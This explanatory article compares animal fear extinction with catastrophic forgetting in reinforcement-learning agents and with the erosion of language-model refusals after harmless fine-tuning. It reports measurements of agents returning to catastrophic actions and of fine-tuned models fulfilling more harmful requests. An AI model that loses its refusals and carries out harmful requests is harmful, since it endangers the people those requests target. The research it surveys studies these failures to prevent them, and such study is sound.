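# Why learned avoidance of rare dangers decays, and what animal fear research explains about it

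## Avoidance, extinction and forgetting: what the terms mean

Avoidance is behaviour that keeps an agent, such as an animal or a computer program, from a harmful outcome it has learned to expect. A dog avoids a shock by jumping a barrier when a warning light comes on, and a program driving a simulated car avoids a crash by keeping away from the edge of the road. Psychologists have studied how animals acquire and lose such behaviour since the early twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject later, when they found that programs that had learned to avoid danger often returned to it as training continued.

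A learner that successfully avoids a danger stops having the experiences that taught it to do so. A dog that always jumps in time gets no more shocks. A driving program that never leaves the road collects no more records of crashes, and it continues training on records of uneventful driving. Whether the learner keeps avoiding the danger depends on how it stores what it learned and on what else it learns afterwards.

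### Fear and avoidance in animals

Much of what psychologists know about learned fear comes from a short procedure called fear conditioning. Charles, Moriarty and colleagues, in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, ran a typical version with rats. Each rat spent three minutes in a small chamber and then heard a 20-second tone that ended with a two-second shock through the floor. Four more tones followed, roughly two minutes apart, each with its own shock. Over the five tones, the rats spent more and more time freezing, meaning they stopped all movement except breathing. Psychologists call the tone the conditional stimulus (the "cue" from here on), the shock the unconditional stimulus, and the freezing the conditioned response.

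Freezing does nothing to prevent the shock, but in an avoidance experiment the animal's action decides whether the shock comes. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes two arrangements. In active avoidance, the shock follows the cue unless the animal does something, such as jumping the barrier. In passive avoidance, the shock comes only if the animal does something. For example, experimenters put a rat in a lit compartment next to a dark one, which rats prefer, and shock it when it crosses over. Afterwards, many rats stay in the light. Escape differs from avoidance because the animal gets away from a shock that has already begun.

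### Learning agents and neural networks

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard setting, in which the agent at each step observes a state *s* (such as a car's position), takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less in this total, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. Its policy is then to take the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random action to explore.

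After each step the program computes a target,

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions *a′* open to the agent in the new state, and moves Q(*s*, *a*) some way towards y. A crash with a large negative reward gives a low target. The estimate for the action that led to the crash falls, and the policy stops choosing that action.

A program could keep these estimates in a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so an agent with a table never forgets what it has learned about a cliff, however long it stays away. Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so researchers use a neural network instead. This is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that computes the estimate for any state. The network is trained by gradient descent: for each weight, the program calculates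 whether raising or lowering it would shrink the gap between estimate and target, then shifts it slightly in that direction.

The agent uses the same weights to estimate the value of many states, so training on one state can change the estimates for others. Suppose the estimate for the edge of a cliff is u + v, and the estimate for the safe path beside it is u. After a fall, training has settled on u = 0 and v = −10, so the estimates are −10 for the edge and 0 for the path. The agent now keeps to the path and earns rewards there, and training raises u to 5 to match them. This also raises the estimate for the edge to −5, although the agent has had no new experience of the edge. If the rewards on the path had been lower than estimated, the edge would have come to look more dangerous instead.

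Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data changes weights that earlier learning also depends on, so the earlier learning is lost. Many agents train on examples from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences, which delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. If the buffer holds only recent experience, the old falls eventually drop out. Lipton and colleagues point out that even if the buffer holds everything, the falls shrink toward zero as a share of the training data. Nothing then stops the network's estimate for the edge from drifting. In their experiments, an agent that had learned to climb a simulated hill safely kept falling off it.

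### Language models that refuse

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then on narrower sets of data, a step called fine-tuning. Some of this fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. Other people may later fine-tune the model again for work unrelated to weapons.

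In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested how such later work affects refusals. They fine-tuned two small, older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. They then gave each model 240 harmful requests and had a third model judge the answers. They measured the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils and is usually reported as the attack success rate (ASR). They also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that merely resemble harmful ones. Both measures are necessary because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful compliance but is useless.

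Refusal counts as avoidance only in an extended sense, because a model that learned to refuse from written examples was never exposed to anything comparable to a shock. Its situation is still roughly similar to the dog's, with a cue (the harmful request), a protective response (the refusal), and a long period of later training in which the cue may never appear.

### Three ways to lose an avoidance

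A learner can lose an avoidance because it meets the cue and nothing bad follows, which is called disconfirmation. In the laboratory, repeated disconfirmation produces extinction, a decline in the learned response. Charles and colleagues extinguished their rats' fear of the tone by playing it 15 times a day for four days, in a different chamber and with no shock. Freezing fell from session to session but returned when the rats heard the tone outside that chamber.

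An animal that avoids a danger successfully rarely finds out when the danger has gone. A dog that jumps a barrier as soon as a buzzer sounds doesn't stay long enough to learn that the experimenter has switched off the shock, and Krypotos and colleagues report that dogs in one such experiment kept jumping. If the experimenter blocks the response, so that the animal has to stay and see that nothing happens, avoidance usually declines. Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015) describe a related effect, called protection from extinction, in *Rethinking Extinction*. When an animal can take an action that prevents the shock, it does not learn from the absence of shock that the cue is safe. The fear returns when the action is no longer available, presumably because the animal had attributed its safety to the action.

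In interference, by contrast, the learner trains on other things and gets no evidence about the danger, but the avoidance weakens because it shares weights with what is being learned. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, for example, harmful compliance averaged over all six orders of the three tasks rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama, even though the tasks included no harmful requests that turned out to be acceptable. In one order, however, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task, but it remained above its starting level.

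This interference may not be entirely accidental. Every example in the three tasks pairs a request with an answer, so the training may have strengthened answering in general. Consistent with this, Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless but alarming-looking requests before the three tasks and 12.3% afterwards. Even so, training a model to answer more in general gives it no information about whether harmful requests have become safe to fulfil.

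Passive decay is loss through the passage of time alone. It is probably what most people mean by forgetting, but the evidence for it in conditioned animals is thin. Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, trained twenty pigeons to peck at a pattern on a lit key for food, and tested small groups of them after delays of up to four years. After the full four years, one bird struck the key at exactly the right spot within two seconds of seeing the pattern, and made about 700 responses in the next hour without any food. Skinner estimated that this was a quarter to a half of what it would have made without the delay. Interference could explain the loss as easily as decay, because these birds had spent the four years in ordinary quarters as breeders and had presumably learned other things there. The pigeons were also working for food, so the experiment is only indirect evidence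 about fear.

To tell the three apart, an experimenter needs groups that have different experiences between the original training and the test: one waits, another learns something unrelated, and a third is exposed to the cue without the harm. If the waiting animals lose as much of the learned response as the others, the passage of time explains the loss. To test the effect of time, Charles and colleagues had half their rats wait 1 day before extinction began and the other half wait 27 days in their home cages. The two groups froze about equally when the tone came back, and their fear then declined at about the same rate. The waiting group is unnecessary for a neural network, because saved weights don't change with time. If a network loses an avoidance, some kind of training caused the loss, and the question is whether that training included the cue.

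Many published experiments don't separate forgetting from extinction. In the rat study *Handling and novel object recognition modulate fear response and endocannabinoid signaling*, experimenters gave young rats one mild shock in a dark compartment, then returned them to the apparatus every two months without shock. Avoidance faded gradually, but after seven months about 40% of the rats still would not cross into the dark. Time had passed for all of them, but only those that crossed could learn that the dark compartment was harmless, so the fading could have come from either forgetting or extinction.

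The breadth of the loss also helps distinguish extinction from interference. After extinguishing rats' fear of the tone in one chamber, Charles and colleagues taught the same rats to fear a clicking sound elsewhere, then played the click in the extinction chamber. The rats froze to it there as much as they did in another familiar chamber, so extinction had taught them about the tone without making the chamber safe in general. Interference isn't limited in this way, and training a model on German summaries and code can change how it responds to a question about weapons.

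Another test is to change the circumstances and see whether the response returns without new training. "An extinguished response is not forgotten," Skinner wrote in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2025); the animal withholds it where extinction took place. If training has overwritten the weights behind a response, the response should stay lost in every setting. This test is less decisive for a network than it sounds, because interference might also mask the old learning while leaving much of it intact.

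Successful avoidance can make the habit last in the dog but fade in a network. Because the dog no longer gets shocked, it has no chance to discover that the shocks have stopped. The network loses the examples that kept its estimates stable, while training goes on changing its weights.

### Two comparisons with animals

Researchers can compare the loss of safe behaviour in programs with extinction in animals in two ways, and the two have opposite implications.

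One comparison treats the safe behaviour as the original learning. The rat's fear of the tone corresponds to the agent's avoidance of the cliff or the model's refusal, and the extinction sessions correspond to the later training that weakens it. On this comparison, the return of an extinguished response would be good news, because a refusal that seems to have gone might still exist in the weights and might come back under the right conditions.

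The other comparison treats the unsafe behaviour as the original learning. A language model acquires the ability to write dangerous instructions from its first, broad training and learns to refuse only afterwards. Safety training then corresponds to extinction, harmful compliance corresponds to the rat's fear, and a return to harmful compliance is a relapse. Dunsmoor and colleagues discuss extinction as the basis of exposure therapy, which clinicians use against anxiety disorders and addiction, and they treat the return of the unwanted response as its main weakness. They also note that what an animal learns in extinction is more fragile than what it learned first, which is a discouraging precedent if refusal is learned second.

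The first comparison fits the agent on the hill fairly well, because the agent learned about the danger and then lost what it had learned. The order of training makes the second a better fit for language models. Neither comparison is exact. The first falls short because extinction requires the cue to appear without its outcome, whereas harmless fine-tuning usually leaves out the harmful request. The second does too, because safety training withholds an outcome but also teaches the model a new response to the request.

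The choice of comparison affects what a developer would try. If refusal is like the rat's fear, the obvious remedy is to keep some experience of the danger in later training. If refusal is like extinction, a developer would worry more about the settings in which safety training took place, and would want it to cover many of them so that the model does not return to its earlier behaviour in an unfamiliar one.

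## How reinforcement-learning agents forget dangers they avoid

An agent that forgets a danger relearns it and then forgets it again, in a cycle. After a catastrophe, such as a fall from a cliff, training lowers the agent's value estimates for the actions that led there, and it stays away. Falls then become rarer in its training data, while training on other experiences keeps changing the weights that produce the estimates for the cliff. Eventually the estimate for heading towards the edge rises above the estimate for keeping away, and the agent falls again. The new falls enter the training data, the estimates for the actions that led to them drop, and the agent stays away again.

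Lipton and colleagues named the problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll the same boulder uphill forever. They described a hypothetical self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to retain its learned avoidance of them.

### Why training on one state changes another

When a network does the estimating, one step of Q-learning changes the weights by the rule

θ ← θ + α · (y − Q(s, a)) · ∇Q(s, a).

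Here θ stands for all the weights, and y is the same target as before. The learning rate α is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient ∇Q(s, a) has one number for each weight, which is how fast the estimate would rise if that weight increased.

The same step also moves other estimates. Call the example in training "new" and an example from earlier training "old". For small steps, the old estimate changes by about

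α · (y_new − Q_new) · (∇Q_old · ∇Q_new),

where the last bracket is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Researchers often write the formula for the loss L instead, which is half the squared gap between estimate and target. To first order,

change in L_old ≈ −α · (∇L_old · ∇L_new).

Training on the new example reduces the error on the old one if the dot product is positive and increases it if the dot product is negative. This increase is called interference.

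The formula also shows why a table doesn't forget. The gradient for an entry has a 1 in that entry's place and a 0 everywhere else, so the dot product of the gradients for two different entries is zero, which is rarely true of the gradients for two inputs to a network.

In the two-weight example from the previous section, the estimate was u + v for the edge of the cliff and u for the path. The gradients are therefore (1, 1) and (1, 0), and their dot product is 1. Starting from u = 0 and v = −10, with a target of 5 for the path and a learning rate of 0.1, one update on the path raises both estimates by 0.5.

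The loss formula predicts no change from this first step because the edge estimate was exactly right beforehand, so its loss gradient was zero. From the second step on, the two gradients conflict and the formula predicts a growing error. The loss can therefore make early forgetting look slower than it is.

Two weights are enough to get both estimates right, with u = 5 and v = −15. But v changes only when the network trains on the edge, and the agent no longer goes there. The network loses one of the estimates because its training data have become one-sided, not because it has too few weights.

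### How rare the danger becomes

Suppose an agent has stored 100 million transitions (single steps of experience), of which 200 ended in a catastrophe, and trains on batches of 32 drawn uniformly at random. The expected number of catastrophes in a batch is 32 × 200 / 100,000,000, or 0.000064. A catastrophe therefore appears about once every 15,600 batches, and the network trains on about 500,000 other examples in between. A larger penalty makes each correction bigger but not more frequent.

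If a buffer keeps only the latest million transitions and 200 of them are catastrophic, one of those 200 would appear about once every 156 batches. A million steps after the last catastrophe, none would remain in the buffer.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured how quickly examples of danger become rare as an agent learns to avoid it. They declared one region of the screen in the video game Pong off limits and penalised the agent for trying to enter it. Early in training, about one observation in 166 was such an attempt. After 200,000 frames, when the agent had learned to keep away, about one in 100,000 was. Designers of newer systems still plan for this. For instance, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a separate buffer for unsafe transitions, because these become rarer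 as the policy improves.

### Two simple environments in which the standard agent fails

Lipton and colleagues built Adventure Seeker, the hill mentioned in the previous section, to demonstrate the problem. The state is the agent's position, a number between 0 and 1, on a slope that rises to the right. Each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. At each turn the agent moves left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to its position. If it passes 1 or drops below 0, it falls off and the episode ends.

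The task has a simple solution, moving right below some threshold and left above it. Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard combination of Q-learning, a neural network and a replay buffer. It quickly found a good policy and stopped falling, but as training went on, it ended up moving right from every position.

Some researchers attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward. Higher is better everywhere on the hill except the last stretch before the edge, which a careful agent doesn't visit. A network trained only on the rest of the hill will probably predict that higher is better all the way to the edge.

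Their other simple test was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

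The drift is easy to understand in Cart-Pole because failure brings no large penalty, only the loss of future rewards. Suppose every failure has left the buffer. Each remaining transition has a reward of 1 and a target of 1 + γ · max Q, so a network can fit the data perfectly by giving the same estimate, 1/(1 − γ), to every action in every state. With γ = 0.99, that estimate is 100. Equal estimates give the agent no basis for choosing which way to push the cart. Training never gets quite this far, because the agent starts dropping the pole and collects new failures, but the example shows that a record of only successes contains little information about how to avoid failure. In line with this, *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) found that ordinary agents with too small a replay buffer never reached stable performance on Cart-Pole.

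These results show that the agents return to the danger, but not why. Q-learning with a neural network can be unstable for other reasons, and an agent that explores by acting at random will have some accidents even if its value estimates are perfect. Lipton and colleagues also tried drawing catastrophes from the replay buffer more often, which didn't help, so rarity may not be the whole explanation. They had more success with a separate network that learns to predict danger.

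### Switching learning off

Saunders and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They treated entering a forbidden region near the bottom of the Pong screen as a catastrophe, although it does no harm in the ordinary game. Their agent used an algorithm called A3C, which has no replay buffer. It updates the network on its latest experience, then discards that experience.

One version of the agent could enter the region but received a penalty larger than the best possible game score, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. The agent learned to avoid the region most of the time, but its catastrophe rate then levelled off above zero.

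To find out why, they turned to another version, in which a program blocked each catastrophic action. The agent still received a penalty for trying, and they counted the attempts. They had the agent either sample actions from its policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one, and they set its learning rate to either the usual 0.0001 or zero, which freezes the weights.

| How the agent picks actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
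|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

While the agent kept learning, removing the randomness from its choice of actions made it attempt the catastrophic action more often, which suggests that bad luck in those choices did not cause the attempts. The rate fell only when learning stopped. Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the policy gave to the catastrophic action after the agent had mastered the game, and found that it kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3.

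This is good evidence that continued training undoes the avoidance. It is weaker evidence that interference is the cause, because a learning rate of zero stops all the effects of training, not just interference. For example, the A3C agent received a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which could raise the probability of an action it had almost abandoned. Freezing the weights is also not much of a remedy for an agent that still has things to learn.

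### What the replay buffer holds

An agent with a buffer can also forget, but it may take longer. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) taught three kinds of agent to park a simulated car in four layouts, one after another, with 500,000 steps on each. Two of the agents lost their skill on the first layout as soon as they moved on to the second. One of them used PPO, a common algorithm that discards each batch of experience after training on it. The third agent, which had a buffer of one million transitions, kept its skill on the first layout until about step 1.25 million.

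By then the buffer held only the most recent million steps, and roughly a quarter of them still came from the first layout. So the agent began to forget well before the last of those early steps was gone. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four layouts at random, each kind of agent did about as well as when it learned a single layout, which confirms that the networks had enough capacity for all four. The experiment tested a skill rather than avoidance of a danger, but the mechanism is the same, and dangers usually start with a much smaller share of the buffer.

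An agent's success can narrow the range of experiences in its buffer even if the task never changes. In *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent had to swing it one way first to build momentum. The buffer held the last 50 episodes, and the agent explored less as training went on.

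After 100 episodes the agent could swing the pendulum up in either direction, though it preferred one. By episode 390 the buffer contained little except swings in the preferred direction, and the agent had forgotten how to swing the pendulum up in the other. Its preference then flipped a few times, so it had to rely on estimates for states it hadn't trained on for a long time. By episode 507 it could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

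An agent that kept all its experiences, and trained more often on those it predicted badly, largely avoided this problem. But the same approach did worse than a short buffer on another task, positioning a steel ball with magnets. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that the ball task required very accurate estimates in the states the agent actually visited, and that fitting all its old experience made those estimates less accurate.

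They also point out a risk in choosing which experiences to keep by how surprising they are. The buffer then overwrites the experiences that the network already predicts well, and they are gone if the predictions later get worse. An agent that has learned to avoid a cliff would first lose its records of the falls it had learned from best. An earlier paper from the same group, *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning* (2015), had already stressed the value of keeping negative experiences that lie far from what a good policy would do.

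### When the penalty itself shrinks

A related cycle occurs in constrained reinforcement learning, where the designer keeps harm separate from reward. Each harmful event adds to a cost, and the average cost per episode, J_C, has to stay below a limit d. A common method trains the agent to maximise J − λ · J_C, where J is the expected reward and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is in effect a price on harm. After each round of training, the program adjusts the price:

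λ ← max(0, λ + K · (J_C − d)),

where K sets how fast it moves. When the cost is above the limit, the price goes up. When the agent is behaving safely, the price comes down, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes.

With a cost limit of 25 and K = 0.01, each update lowers λ by 0.2 for a careful agent whose cost is 5. If the cost stays there, λ falls from 2 to zero in ten updates. As λ falls, the agent trains with less weight on harm. If the hazards lie between the agent and its rewards, its cost will climb, but λ doesn't start to rise until the cost has passed 25, and by then λ may be close to zero.

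Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied this in simulated robots that had to reach goals in an arena full of hazards. In most of the environments, the cost overshot the limit or kept oscillating around it. The cost and the multiplier λ rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart. This follows from the formula, because λ falls while the cost is under the limit and is therefore lowest just as the cost rises back to the limit.

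The remedy adds two terms to the update. One responds to the size of the current violation, and the other to any increase in cost, even below the limit. These terms damped the swings and kept rewards high. Raising K alone also reduced the swings, but at high values the agent earned less reward.

The low multiplier λ causes this cycle, which looks like forgetting from outside. The agent's network may still predict a hazard's cost accurately, but a low λ gives that prediction little weight, and replaying old accidents would not raise λ. The cycle is closer to disconfirmation than to interference, because the agent returns to the hazard and finds the punishment milder than before. It also requires a limit d above zero. Costs are never negative, so with d = 0 the formula can only raise λ or leave it unchanged, and the agent may become too cautious to do its job.

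Engineers are still working on the oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a broadly recognised challenge, even for methods with a single multiplier, and reports that giving each state its own multiplier makes it worse. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller that includes both the original update and Stooke and colleagues' version as special cases.

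### Newer evidence on forgotten safety constraints

Most experiments on forgotten dangers date from 2018 or earlier and used small networks, but later work has not overturned the basic finding. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, including reinforcement learning. They also cite earlier work on "policy churn", in which a few updates change a value-based agent's preferred action in a large share of its possible states. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes large language models that also lose earlier successes within a single run of reinforcement learning, though its examples are tasks such as mathematics and coding, not dangers.

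*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of safety constraints. In one of its three environments, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, with two million training steps on each. A coffee mug stood in the way throughout, and the agent received a penalty for tipping it.

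One of the agents used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each update to keep the expected cost within the limit. Its violations jumped when it moved from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. This could be due to inexperience, because a new task calls for new movements. Violations jumped again when the agent returned to the button four million steps later. Inexperience explains this second jump less well, because the agent had already learned the task. Coursey and colleagues conclude that it had forgotten the constraint.

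This case differs somewhat from the cycle on the hill because the mug was there in every task, so the agent kept encountering the danger. It lost the constraint because the rest of the task changed. An agent can apparently forget a danger that is still present, and forgetting should be harder to prevent when the danger also disappears from training.

How much an agent forgets depends heavily on the training method. In a second environment, a running robot had to stay under a speed limit while it lost and regained its legs. Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting as the reward an agent had lost when it returned to a condition it had trained in before, divided by the range of rewards. CPO scored 0.59, while PPO, which has no safety constraint, scored 0.24. Stooke and colleagues' improved multiplier also scored 0.24, with less than a tenth of PPO's violations, so a safety constraint doesn't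 have to make an agent more forgetful. However, this measure covers performance on the task, so an agent could score well and still have forgotten the speed limit.

None of the eight methods solved the problem in all three environments. One of Coursey and colleagues' own methods subtracts the cost from the reward and resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It avoided the jump in violations with the coffee mug, but it completed only 14% of the arm's tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so some of its safety probably came from getting less done.

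## Why animals often keep avoiding after the danger is gone

The agents in the previous section drifted back to the dangers they had learned to avoid. Animals, by contrast, often keep avoiding a danger for hundreds of trials after it is gone, and psychologists have tried for decades to explain why.

### How fear changes from trial to trial

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published what became the standard model of conditioning. Each cue has an associative strength, V, which measures how strongly it predicts the shock. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

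change in V = rate × (outcome − summed V).

The outcome is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it didn't. The summed V is the total strength of all the cues present and represents how much shock the animal expected. The bracket is the prediction error, and learning stops when it reaches zero.

Suppose a tone has a strength V of 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The first time the animal hears the tone without a shock, V changes by 0.2 × (0 − 1) = −0.2 and falls to 0.8. Each further exposure removes a fifth of what is left, so after ten exposures V is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If the animal never hears the tone, V stays at 1 however long it waits, because the rule has no term for the passage of time.

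This explains why an animal that avoids a place entirely stays afraid of it. It doesn't yet explain the dog in the barrier experiment, which hears the buzzer on every trial and gets no shock. By the calculation above, its fear should shrink by a fifth each time.

The explanation treats the jump itself as a cue. *From safety to frustration* (Cassaday, Muir and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on conditioned inhibitors, cues that signal the absence of an outcome the animal would otherwise expect. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, such a cue has a negative strength. If the buzzer has a strength of 1 and the jump (or whatever the dog sees and feels as it lands) has a strength of −1, they add up to zero. The dog expects no shock and gets none, so the prediction error is zero and neither strength changes. The dog could jump a thousand times and still fear the buzzer just as much. This would account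 for the protection from extinction that Dunsmoor and colleagues describe.

The jump's strength reaches −1 only if the dog sometimes fails to jump in time. Those failures push the buzzer's strength back towards 1, while the successes push the jump's strength down until the two cancel. If the failures stop sooner, the jump only partly protects the dog's fear of the buzzer from fading. Suppose the buzzer is at 1 and the jump at −0.6 when the dog takes its last shock. The sum is 0.4, so the dog still partly expects a shock, and each trial without one lowers both strengths equally until they settle at 0.8 and −0.8. The dog has then lost a fifth of its fear and will lose no more as long as it keeps jumping.

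If the experimenter then blocks the jump, the jump's −0.8 is no longer part of the sum. The dog expects a shock again, and when none comes, its fear of the buzzer falls in the ordinary way.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is the same as the gradient step in the previous section for a network that adds up one weight per cue. Like a table, it leaves the weights of absent cues unchanged, so it doesn't explain how a brain keeps unrelated learning from interfering with fear.

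Experiments support the idea that avoidance produces its own safety signals. Cassaday and colleagues cite work from 1983 in which a safety signal protected a conditioned fear response from extinction. They also describe rats that could prevent a shock by pressing either of two levers and preferred the one that also turned on a safety signal. In *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024), participants could cancel an unpleasant outcome by pressing the space bar at the right moment. A successful press produced a safety signal instead, and in later tests without any unpleasant outcomes, the chance to produce that signal reinforced pressing.

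*Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* presents a computer model of experiments in which leaving out the safety signal sped up the extinction of avoidance in females but not in males. Its simulations suggest that the signal acts as a small reward for avoiding, which would help maintain avoidance whether or not the signal also protects the fear from extinction.

### Two-factor theory and the dogs that kept jumping

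Early researchers struggled to explain avoidance at all, because a dog that jumps in time gets no shock, and behaviourists were reluctant to explain an action by an event that had not happened. Orval Mowrer proposed a two-factor theory in 1947, which Krypotos and colleagues describe in detail. The animal first learns to fear the warning cue through ordinary fear conditioning. It then finds that some action gets it away from the cue or turns the cue off. Its fear drops and the relief reinforces the action, while the absence of the shock, in Mowrer's view, is a by-product.

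*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes an experiment that fits this theory well. Rodents received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on and could not avoid it. The experimenters then made an avoidance response available and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals responded faster and faster, although there were no more shocks to avoid. Relief from fear could have taught them to do this.

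But the theory also implies that avoidance should undo itself. As the cue keeps appearing without the shock, the animal's fear of it should fade. Escaping the cue then brings less relief, so the avoidance response should weaken. If the shocks were still switched on, the animal would slow down, get shocked and learn again, much like Lipton and colleagues' agent on the hill.

In a 1953 study, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne used a very strong shock to train dogs to jump a barrier at a warning signal. They then turned the shock off and gave the signal for another 200 trials, and the dogs kept jumping throughout. About ten trials after mastering the response, the dogs were jumping before they showed any bodily sign of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, so relief from fear could hardly have been reinforcing those jumps.

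Solomon and his colleagues also tried to stop the jumping. They either blocked the dogs with a sheet of glass, so that they had to stay and find out that no shock came, or shocked them for jumping. Neither method worked on most of the dogs, but combining them usually did. The jumping was harder to stop than the Rescorla-Wagner rule would suggest, since blocking the jump should have removed the protection and let the fear extinguish. The fear may have extinguished without ending the jumping. Krypotos and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that dogs can keep jumping after their fear has been treated, which would mean that something other than fear was driving them.

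Solomon and Wynne offered another explanation in 1954. They proposed that a dog jumping within a second or two hears too little of the signal to become very afraid, so its fear has little chance to extinguish. If the dog slowed down, the fear would return and speed it up again.

Kamin, Brimer and Black tested in 1963 whether fear and avoidance rise and fall together. They trained groups of rats to avoid a shock until they had done so 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. They then played the warning signal in a different box, where the rats were pressing a lever for food. Frightened rats press less, so the drop in pressing measures fear. The rats trained to avoid the shock 27 times in a row were less afraid of the signal than those trained to avoid it nine times in a row.

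This result was a problem for Mowrer's theory, but less of one for the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Under that rule, a run of successes can remove part of the fear and leave the rest protected, as in the example of the buzzer and the jump. The experiment shows that fear can decline while avoidance stays strong, but not that avoidance can continue with no fear at all.

Two-factor theory had other problems. Rats can learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals with no warning, even though there seems to be no cue to escape from. The theory's defenders replied that the passage of time can itself become a frightening cue. Avoidance is also only weakly linked to visible fear. The usual answer, given in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, a study guide to a textbook on learning, is to define fear as a central state or an expectation instead of an outward reaction such as freezing. This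 definition reconciles the theory with the dogs' heartbeats but makes the theory harder to test.

### Expectations and habits

In a theory published in 1973, Martin Seligman and James Johnston dropped fear from the explanation of established avoidance. They proposed that the animal expects no shock if it responds and a shock if it doesn't. It prefers no shock, so it responds. Only contrary evidence weakens an expectation, and a dog that always jumps gets none, because each jump confirms the first expectation and leaves the second untested. The dog may have needed fear to learn the response, but it can now jump calmly.

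This explanation fits the dogs well, since they were calm and kept avoiding. It fits less well with animals that gradually stop avoiding even though they are free to continue, because a successful response should never give them a reason to stop.

A later explanation comes from reinforcement learning. An actor-critic is an agent with two parts. The critic learns how good or bad each state is, and the actor learns how strongly to prefer each action. Both learn from the same error,

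δ = r + γ · value(s′) − value(s),

where value(s) is the critic's estimate for state s and the other symbols are those of Q-learning. Danger has a negative value here, whereas in the Rescorla-Wagner model a cue for shock has a positive strength.

Take γ as 1, and suppose the critic's value is −1 for the buzzer and 0 for the far side of the barrier. When the dog jumps, δ = 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1. This is the relief in Mowrer's theory, and it strengthens the actor's preference for jumping. It also raises the critic's value for the buzzer. Over many safe trials that value approaches zero, and so does δ. The fear is then gone, and the actor has stopped learning. But nothing has weakened the actor's preference for jumping, so the dog keeps jumping.

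In Mowrer's theory, a response extinguishes once it no longer brings relief, whereas in an actor-critic model it weakens only if its outcome is worse than expected. This small difference is enough to produce avoidance without fear.

Avoidance that takes effort will fade eventually. Suppose the effort of each jump counts as a reward of −0.1. The buzzer's value then settles at −0.1, because hearing it now leads to a jump. If the dog happens to stay put, no shock comes and δ = 0 + 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, which strengthens staying. A dog that nearly always jumps will rarely learn that staying is safe, so the decline begins slowly. The more effort a jump takes, the more each safe stay strengthens staying. *Computation in Psychotherapy* describes a similar simulated agent, which receives a small penalty for jumping and whose avoidance wanes after a number of trials without shock. The rodents in the light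 experiment also avoided less over time. After 270 shock-free trials, they were waiting longer than the delay at which the shock had once arrived.

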